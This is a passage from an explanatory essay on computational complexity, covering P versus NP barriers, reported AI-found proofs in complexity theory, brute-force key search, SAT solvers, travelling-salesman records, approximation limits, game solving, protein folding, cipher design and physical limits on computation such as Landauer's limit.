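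The situation was similar for *circuits*, networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Any polynomial-time program can be translated into circuits with polynomially many gates, so proving that some NP problem needs more than that would prove P ≠ NP. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but his proof gives no specific example. For explicitly defined functions, the best lower bound as of 2022 was about 3.1n gates, proved by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang. With 1,000 input bits, that is about 3,100 gates, compared with roughly 10²⁹⁸ for a typical function.

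### Why a proof is hard

Theorists have shown that several of their own techniques cannot settle P versus NP. One is the method behind the hierarchy theorem, whose program D imitates other programs and contradicts every one that is too fast. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving all programs access to an *oracle*, a device that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. The hierarchy proof works with any oracle, because D can ask the oracle the same questions as the program it imitates. An argument that relied on imitation alone would therefore give the same answer for both oracles, and would be wrong about one of them.

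Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different obstacle in the 1990s. Most proofs that a function needs large circuits use some property that random functions usually have and functions with small circuits lack. A program can test for this property reasonably quickly, given the function's full table of values. The same test would distinguish random functions from the imitations that cryptographers build from small circuits. If some imitations are too hard to distinguish from random functions, as most cryptographers believe, then no such property exists, and no proof of this type, called a *natural proof*, can show that an NP problem needs large circuits.

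### What P = NP would change

With a practical method for satisfiability, a firm could find the best schedule rather than just a good one. A mathematician could ask a computer to find any proof of up to, say, a million symbols, since a program can check proofs quickly. The method would also threaten most cryptography, including the digital signatures that authenticate payments and software. But a proof that P = NP might not provide a usable method. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios (*AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026) that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

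Even if P = NP, the fastest method might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be far too slow in practice. In 1973, Levin described a program that would find satisfying settings in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs every possible program side by side, giving more time to shorter ones, and checks whatever they output. If the shortest fast program were 1,000 bits long, Levin's would be roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower.

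Even if P = NP, the halting problem would still be undecidable, sorting 100 items by comparison would still take at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, and generalised chess would still need exponential time. Raz's encryption would remain secure against an eavesdropper with little memory. P = NP would help only with questions whose answers a program can check quickly, which excludes tasks where nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good answer.

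A proof that P ≠ NP would change less. It would confirm that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances that arise in practice might still be easy. It also would not show that encryption is safe, since factoring could still be easy.

### What AI systems have proved

AI systems have proved results in complexity theory since 2025, including some that experts had thought far out of reach. At first, they contributed parts of proofs by people. In September 2025, Aaronson reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had suggested a construction for a theorem about QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. The theorem, described in *The QMA Singularity*, limits how far a standard technique can reduce the chance of error in checking a quantum proof. Aaronson and his co-author could check the construction themselves. In the same month, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial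 Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies and tests programs, to find graphs for proofs that certain problems are hard to approximate. These graphs had up to 163 points, while previous work had reached only 12.

By September 2026 a model could find a whole proof. In 1986 Håstad had proved strong lower bounds for circuits with a fixed number of layers, and the aim of *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) was to obtain such bounds by a different method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the first proof on its own, but its bound was much weaker than Håstad's. The human author then found a way to improve the bound, and worked out that a stronger version of one intermediate result would make it match Håstad's, up to a constant that depends on the number of layers. The paper also includes a proof of that final bound.

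On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each made a much larger claim, that an AI model had disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and a colleague proposed this hypothesis in 1999. It holds that the worst-case time for 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed c above 1. Hundreds of papers use it to argue that other problems are hard. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* describes the hypothesis as the claim that computers must try nearly every possible answer, but that is too strong, since c could be as small as 1.01.

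According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying settings of a 3-SAT formula in subexponential time and polynomial memory. Subexponential time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. It can still outgrow every polynomial, as 2^√n does, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP.

OpenAI's model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The checked version has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that it still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, agreed to help organise an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* says the three warned readers not to treat their involvement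 as certification.

On 23 November both companies published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger grids both are sums of many products, more than six billion for a 13 × 13 grid (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly because the minus signs make most of the work cancel. Valiant conjectured that no circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent.

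Aaronson (2026) gives the size of the new bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about n to a power steps, where the power grows as the cube root of log n. In OpenAI's proof, the power grows as the fourth root of log n. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the power in Anthropic's bound reaches 10 only when n is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. By comparison, the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. Both proofs end with the same general kind of argument as the hierarchy theorem, and Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

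How far to trust these proofs depends on what the computer checked. Three independently written programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, so a faulty logical step is very unlikely. But Anthropic's documentation states that no human mathematician has checked the proof, and Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Someone still has to check that by reading the definitions, which is much less work than reading 70 pages of argument. An error in the definitions is possible but would be fairly easy to find.

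The day after, OpenAI published a proof that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25, ignoring factors smaller than any power of n. The standard method takes n³, and Volker Strassen made the first improvement in 1969, to about n^2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the method, because he had not expected proving it to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI supplied a Lean version of this result too. Aaronson now assumes that any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, though he expects people may need years to understand the proofs.

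Human experts have examined some of the other results more closely. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient programs can approximate a large family of problems. Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues, including Håstad and the conjecture's proposer, Subhash Khot. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reported that she gave two well-received talks on it. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They credited the main ideas to an AI model, and checked and simplified the argument themselves.

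P versus NP remained open after both companies published their proofs of Valiant's conjecture. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed it as unsolved. That autumn, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture. He wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade was more cautious, saying that settling the question would still take new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

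## What does brute-force search cost, and when can it be avoided?

*Brute-force search* means trying every candidate answer. It can solve any problem in NP, because a program can check each candidate quickly, and its running time is the number of candidates multiplied by the time per check. People can solve many NP-hard problems far faster than this on the instances they meet in practice, but nobody knows a much faster way to find the secret key of a good cipher.

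### Guessing a secret key

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of bits. An attacker who knows roughly what the message should look like can try keys one by one until the unscrambled result makes sense. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible values.

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has 56-bit keys. Officials later claimed that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second. The machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking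 DES*, the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The Bitcoin network is probably the largest brute-force search now running. Its computers guess numbers, competing to find one that gives a small enough result when a scrambling function processes it together with a batch of transactions. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) put the average rate in late November 2026 at 1.04 × 10²¹ guesses a second. Bitcoin chips can't test cipher keys, but the rate shows roughly how large a search people have been willing to pay for. The table shows how long trying every key would take at each rate.

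| Key length | Number of keys | EFF's 1998 machine | At the Bitcoin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days | 0.00007 seconds |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 19 days | 0.00014 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 440,000 years | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 460 billion years | 39 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 10 billion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵⁸ years | 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ years |

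The Bitcoin network makes about 12 billion times as many guesses a second as EFF's machine did, but that only lets it search keys about 33 bits longer in the same time. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys makes the most widely used modern cipher about 40% slower, but it multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 256 bits, energy becomes an obstacle as well as time. A quantum computer could in theory search faster, which is one reason for choosing the longer key.

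### How one deduction replaces many guesses

A satisfiability formula with 20 variables has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. Suppose that its conditions include these five:

1. x₁ is true, or x₂ is true.
2. x₂ is false, or x₃ is true.
3. x₃ is false, or x₁ is true.
4. x₁ is false, or x₄ is true.
5. x₄ is false, or x₅ is false.

If x₁ is false, condition 1 makes x₂ true, condition 2 then makes x₃ true, and condition 3 fails. So x₁ must be true, and this deduction eliminates 524,288 settings without trying any of them. Condition 4 then makes x₄ true and condition 5 makes x₅ false, which leaves 131,072 settings, an eighth of the original number.

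Programs called SAT solvers do the same thing on a much larger scale. A solver guesses the value of one variable, works out the consequences, guesses another, and continues until it finds a satisfying setting or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and records a new condition that forbids that combination. If those guesses were "x₇ is true" and "x₁₂ is false", the new condition excludes a quarter of all settings for the rest of the run. This technique is called *conflict-driven clause learning*, where "clause" is the technical word for a condition.

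Abraham (2018), in *SAT solving techniques*, reported that the best solvers could handle industrial formulas with more than a million variables and ten million conditions. The number of possible settings for a million variables has more than 300,000 digits. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) describes instances with millions of variables as routine in checking chip designs, analysing software and planning.

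The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that formulas people construct as tests are often very hard for the same solvers, although many are much smaller than the industrial ones. One famous family encodes the question of whether n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. The answer is clearly no, and with 20 holes the formula has only 420 variables. A solver that can count settles the question at once, but standard solvers rely on a kind of deduction called *resolution*, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes.

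Nobody fully understands why industrial formulas are so much easier. One popular explanation was that their variables form communities, with many conditions inside each community and few between them. Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure, so communities alone can't be the reason. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) proposes a different measure of structure, the proofdoor. When the experimenters scrambled formulas that a solver had handled well, the proofdoors grew and the solver slowed down. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated formulas, but engineers still can't use it to predict which formulas will be easy.

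### Finding the shortest route

Brute force can solve the travelling salesman problem when there are only a few stops. Eight errands from home allow 20,160 round trips, if direction doesn't matter, and a phone can check them all in an instant. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, an online essay, says that checking whether a route for eight errands could be shorter "requires exponential time", but NP-hardness concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of stops, and doesn't imply that eight stops are hard.

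A laptop would need roughly 1,000 years to find the shortest tour of 22 cities by checking all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours one by one. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that 22 cities would take a laptop this long, but a method Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 takes a few seconds. It needs only about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or two billion for 22. For each set of cities and each last stop, it keeps only the shortest path, since a longer path through the same cities to the same stop can't be part of the shortest tour.

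Their method is still exponential and would be useless for the 81,998 bars, which allow about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ tours. The mathematician William Cook and his colleagues found the shortest one in 2025 by closing in on it from two sides:

1. A program looks for a good tour by making repeated improvements. No shortest tour can be longer than the one it finds.
2. A second program gives every link between two stops a fraction from 0 to 1. The fractions at each stop must add up to two, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. Linear programming finds the fractions with the smallest total length. Every real tour also obeys these rules, so no tour can be shorter than this total.
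3. The result may contain half-used links or several separate loops. The program then adds a rule that every tour obeys but this result breaks, such as that any group of stops must have links to the rest that add up to at least two. Each added rule can raise the minimum.
4. If a gap remains, the program picks a link and divides the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It repeats the process for each group, and discards a group once its minimum shows that it can't contain a better tour.

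Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a tour that would take 178 days to walk, the day after he confirmed receiving the data. Proving that no tour was even a second shorter, based on the routing software's walking times, took until March. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that the search divided the tours into only 2,121 groups. The search for the shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs had needed more than half a million.

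| Exact solution | Stops | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| British pubs (2018) | 49,687 | 250 years |
| Korean bars (2025) | 81,998 | 44 years |
| Points in a chip-design problem (2006) | 85,900 | 136 years |
| Stars in three dimensions | 109,399 | 128 days |

The processors differed, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the instance with the fewest stops took the longest and the one with the most took the least time. The chip-design problem long held the record. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* says that the star tour has a claim to the record, but that the pub crawl was much harder to solve. The team has also solved a version with 119,614 stars, which it is reluctant to count because 10,215 of the points form an outer rim.

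For larger instances, the best known tour and the proven lower bound don't match, but they are close. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened it by 44 metres, out of about 7.5 million kilometres. The lower bound dates from 2007, so the tour may well be closer to optimal than anyone has proved. Cook and Helsgaun found a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is within 0.00074% of the shortest. Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) quotes them comparing this to driving from New York to Los Angeles on a route within half a city block of the best one. For 1.33 billion stars, Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* describes a tour guaranteed to be within 0.38% of the shortest.

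### Ways round a worst-case result

If P ≠ NP, no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. There are ways around each part of this limit, and *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists several. A program may need to handle only typical instances, as SAT solvers do, or may settle for an approximation, as with the world tour. It can also use randomness, or its users can change the problem.

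Randomness can also protect a program from inputs that would make it slow. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks an item, divides the rest of the list into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, a list of a million items already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks at random, it needs about 25 million on average, whatever the order of the list, so nobody can prepare a bad list in advance.

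Random choices can also shrink an exponential search. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a method for 3-SAT that starts from a random setting, picks a condition that fails, and flips one of its three variables at random. After about 3n flips, it starts again from another random setting. If the formula has a satisfying setting, the expected number of starts grows roughly as (4/3)ⁿ. With 100 variables, that means about 3 × 10¹² starts, compared with 10³⁰ settings for brute force. The growth is still exponential, and most theorists believe that randomness alone can't make NP-hard problems solvable in polynomial time.

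Changing the problem often helps most in practice. Packing the most valuable selection of items into a suitcase with a weight limit is NP-hard, and 50 items allow about 10¹⁵ selections. If the limit is 23 kilograms and the traveller rounds each weight up to the next 100 grams, a program can go through the items one at a time, updating a table of the best value for each of the 230 possible total weights. That takes 50 × 230 = 11,500 steps. The program might miss a slightly better selection that rounding made too heavy, but few travellers would mind. Changing the physical setting can also make a problem easier. In Gwern's example, a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that the robots no longer have to work out where they are from what they see.

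### How good can an approximation be?

Fast programs can guarantee much better solutions for some NP-hard problems than for others. For the suitcase problem, finer rounding brings the packed value within any chosen percentage of the best possible, and the running time grows only polynomially as that percentage shrinks.

For the travelling salesman problem, how close a fast method can be guaranteed to get to the shortest tour depends on the distances. If going directly is never longer than making a detour, a simple method guarantees a tour at most twice the shortest length. It first finds the shortest network of links that connects all the cities, which is easy. This network can't be longer than the best tour, because removing one link from that tour leaves a network that still connects every city. The method then follows the network around, using each link twice and taking a short cut past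 any city already visited.

If the "distances" can be any numbers, such as ticket prices, no fixed guarantee of this kind is possible unless P = NP. It is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip can visit all n cities once each using only existing roads. If each road is priced at 1 and each missing road at a million times n, a trip that uses only roads costs n, and any other trip costs more than a million times as much. A program that always came within a factor of a million of the cheapest trip could therefore decide whether a roads-only trip exists.

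Håstad's theorem that beating seven eighths on 3-SAT is NP-hard in general also depends on creating a gap. A condition with three different variables fails for only one of their eight settings, which is why satisfying seven eighths is easy. Håstad showed how to translate any NP question into a formula in which all the conditions can hold if the answer is "yes", but at most slightly more than seven eighths can hold if the answer is "no". In a formula with 8,000 conditions, the "no" case might allow at most 7,050. If a program could always satisfy at least 7,100 conditions whenever all 8,000 can be satisfied, counting the conditions it satisfied would answer the original question.

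In other problems the threshold is a less simple number. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A random division separates half of the rival pairs on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, guaranteeing any larger fixed percentage is NP-hard.

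These thresholds are worst-case results too. Håstad's theorem doesn't prevent a solver from satisfying every condition of an industrial formula, as solvers regularly do.

### Solved games and well-played games

*Solving* a game means proving what happens if both sides play perfectly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and their proof needed roughly 10¹⁴ calculations. They worked out the result of each of the roughly 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions they had already worked out.

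The search could skip most positions because proving that White can at least draw requires considering every move by Black but only one good reply to each. If each side always had ten moves, looking 20 moves ahead would mean 10²⁰ lines of play, but a proof for one side would involve only about 10¹⁰ of them. The proof gives a way to draw from the opening position, but it doesn't determine the result of every position that might arise after a mistake.

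Chess is far beyond the reach of this approach. People have computed the result of every position with up to seven pieces, but nobody knows whether perfect play from the start leads to a draw. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Programs nevertheless play both games far better than people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600 on their own lists. The two scales aren't exactly comparable, but on a single scale, a player rated 700 points lower would be expected to get less than 2% of the maximum score.

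Chess programs can estimate which side is better instead of calculating a position's true value, and look ahead only along promising lines. Better estimates reduce the amount of searching. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, in a 2017 match. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, about a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

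Nobody can beat a program that follows the checkers proof, but a program that is only a strong player can lose to an unusual opponent. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. It found a way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and repeatedly beat programs of this kind.

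### Why protein folding gave way

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In one standard model, the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, and the best shape brings as many water-repelling ones as possible next to each other. In 1998, two groups proved that finding the best shape in this model is NP-hard.

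In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements. It avoids searching through the possible shapes by using a neural network trained on structures that scientists had already measured. The network compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

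The hardness theorem is about arbitrary chains, so AlphaFold didn't refute it. The proofs construct chains whose best shape encodes the answer to another hard problem, and there is no reason for a living cell to contain them. Cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution favours chains that do. A natural protein also doesn't have to reach its best possible shape. For example, the prion proteins behind mad cow disease can stay in their normal form for years and then misfold into a more stable one. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because it has less evidence to work with, and it doesn't prove that the shape it predicts is the best one.

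### Why ciphers leave nothing to deduce

Unlike evolution, which selected proteins that fold easily, cryptographers select ciphers that are hard to break. The *Advanced Encryption Standard* (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001 to replace DES, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles each block of the message in ten rounds. Most rounds replace every byte using a fixed table, move the bytes around, mix them together and combine the result with part of the key.

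Without the table, every output bit would be the parity of certain message and key bits, and an attacker who knew some of the message could find the key by Gaussian elimination, as in parity learning. Repeated mixing also prevents an attacker from approaching the right key step by step. Within a few rounds every output bit depends on every key bit, and changing one key bit changes about half of the output, so a key with 127 correct bits gives output that looks as random as a completely wrong one. Mixing hinders SAT solvers too, because a solver has to guess most of the key before it reaches a contradiction, and the condition it then learns excludes very few other keys. Solvers have broken versions of ciphers shortened to a few rounds.

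Cryptographers test a design by looking for any regularity that allows an attack faster than brute force. They found some in DES, and in 1994 Mitsuru Matsui used a slight statistical bias to recover a key. He needed about 2⁴³ blocks of text whose contents he already knew, so EFF's brute-force search was more practical. The best published attack on full AES with a 128-bit key, from 2011, reduces the work by a factor of about four. At the Bitcoin rate, it would still take more than two billion years.

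Nobody has proved that AES has no better shortcut, so its security is a conjectured limit. The lack of a proof doesn't settle whether AI will find one. In any case, attackers usually steal the key or exploit faulty software instead of breaking AES itself.

Public-key encryption can't avoid structure. Anyone can scramble a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can unscramble it, so the two keys must be mathematically related. In the widely used RSA system, the published key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Researchers factored an 829-bit product in 2020 without trying every possible divisor, which would have meant testing up to about 2⁴¹⁴ candidates. Because of such shortcuts, RSA keys now usually have at least 2,048 bits, while 128 are enough for AES.

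## What limits does physics set on any computer?

A computer that erased even one bit of memory per guess would use more energy trying every 256-bit key than the Sun will ever emit. This follows from *Landauer's limit*, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

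### Why erasing a bit takes energy

John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation must dissipate about this much energy. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so.

The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so one could in principle work out the system's past from its exact present state. Resetting a memory cell to 0 leaves the cell in the same state whether it held 0 or 1, so the difference must survive elsewhere, in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This doubles the number of states the surroundings could be in, which raises their entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2. At temperature T, the reset must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings.

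In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit with a microscopic glass bead in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions and pushed the bead to one side. As they did this more slowly, the average heat released fell towards the limit and levelled off there. Later experiments with tiny magnets also agreed with the limit.

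There are 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, so erasing one bit for each takes 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, or 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime of about ten billion years. Trying every key would therefore need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Assuming only one erased bit per guess is generous, because testing a key takes thousands of logical operations.

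Even if the computer were cooled to 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of empty space, the search would still need about 25 billion Suns. Searching for a 128-bit key would take at least about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the electricity that Britain uses in a year, so Landauer's limit alone doesn't protect keys that short.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erases anything can in principle avoid Landauer's limit. Ordinary logic gates lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The *Toffoli gate* avoids this loss. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits. Engineers can build any logical function from such gates.

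This might seem only to postpone the cost, since unwanted intermediate results pile up until somebody has to erase them. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing:

1. Run the program forwards using reversible steps, and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This loses nothing, because the original is still there.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank memory.

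Only the input and the copied answer remain. Yves Lecerf had described reversible Turing machines ten years earlier, but his paper received only one citation between 1963 and 1992, according to Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

Bennett's method roughly doubles the running time, but it needs enough memory to record the whole run, which is at least about a trillion bits for a trillion steps. In 1989 he published a way to use less memory by taking more time. To get through two segments of a run, the computer works out the state after the first, uses it to work out the state after the second, and then runs the first segment in reverse to clear the midpoint, making three runs in all. Dividing each half in the same way, ten levels deep, gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs for 1,024 segments. The computer never holds more than 11 saved states besides the first,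 and it records only one segment at a time. A trillion-step program would need about a billion bits for its record instead of a trillion, but would take more than 100 times as long as the original. Reilly and Lloyd correctly state that reversible computing need only increase memory by a constant factor, but the classic method that achieves this can take exponentially long.

The hardware also has to run slowly, because a circuit loses less energy when its voltages change gradually. Doubling the time each change takes roughly halves the loss.

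A reversible computer that makes errors still has to use some energy under Landauer's limit, because correcting a wrong bit leaves a record of the error that the computer must eventually erase. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that it must erase about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step, where ε is the chance of an error. With one error in a billion steps, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per step. A reversible search through all the 256-bit keys, at one step per key, would then need the lifetime energy output of about 90,000 Suns. It would need less than one Sun's output only if errors were rarer than about one in 10¹⁴ steps. Landauer's limit therefore rules out the search for any machine that erases bits as today's do, but not for every conceivable machine.

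### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

The London company Vaire Computing is trying to make reversible chips commercially. It claims its components could halve the electricity many computations need, but nobody had independently verified this when Fortune reported it in May 2025 (Kahn, 2025). Its test chip, Ice River, passes energy back and forth between the logic and a resonator, an oscillating circuit that works like a pendulum. The power supply is also on the chip. MIT researchers demonstrated reversible logic in the 1990s, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

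Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire's chip had an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by the chip's, the adding circuit used 29% less energy. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* gives a similar saving of about 30%, and describes the chip as a proof of concept unlikely to persuade the largest data-centre operators yet. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple and that the second would aim for competitive speed, power and size.

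A 30% saving would be useful, but it has little to do with Landauer's limit, since modern transistors use tens of thousands of times the energy at that limit per operation. Markov describes reversible superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvins and used less energy than Landauer's limit for erasure, but they did not appear to work at large sizes. Vaire expects all computing to be reversible within 15 years, but Ice River's results are a long way from supporting that.

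### Energy and speed

The energy a computer contains also limits its speed, whether or not any of that energy turns into heat. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level takes at least h/(4E) to change into a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the first. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 is one such change.

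According to quantum mechanics, the system's state is a mixture of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from the original when the parts have drifted far enough out of step. With little energy, they drift slowly. The proof is short:

1. Let pₙ be the share of the part with energy Eₙ. After time t, that part has turned through an angle θₙ = 2πEₙt/h.
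2. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only if the average of cos θₙ and the average of sin θₙ, weighted by the shares pₙ, are both zero.
3. For any x from 0 upward, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Taking the weighted average of both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h.
4. Therefore t ≥ h/4E.

A system with one joule of energy can change state at most 6 × 10³³ times a second if it switches back and forth between two states. If it goes through a long sequence of states that are all different, the maximum is half that. Dividing the energy among many parts that work in parallel doesn't raise the total number of changes per second, because each part slows down in proportion to its share of the energy.

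Hans Bremermann published a similar limit in 1962, of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. He derived it from the uncertainty principle and Einstein's E = mc². *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) objects that he ignored the size of the processor and so assumed that signals cross it instantly. A one-kilogram processor doing one operation at a time at this rate would spend about 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds on each. *Modified Planck units* (2017) points out that this is far shorter than the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, at which present theories of space and time stop being reliable. Other physicists heavily criticised Bremermann's derivation, but *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* considers a limit of this form partly vindicated by other arguments.

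### How much information fits in a region

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory while studying black holes. When a box falls into a black hole, its entropy, or disorder, disappears from view, but under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't decrease. The black hole has its own entropy, which grows with its surface area, so the law holds only if the black hole gains at least as much entropy as the box contained. Bekenstein concluded that a region of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

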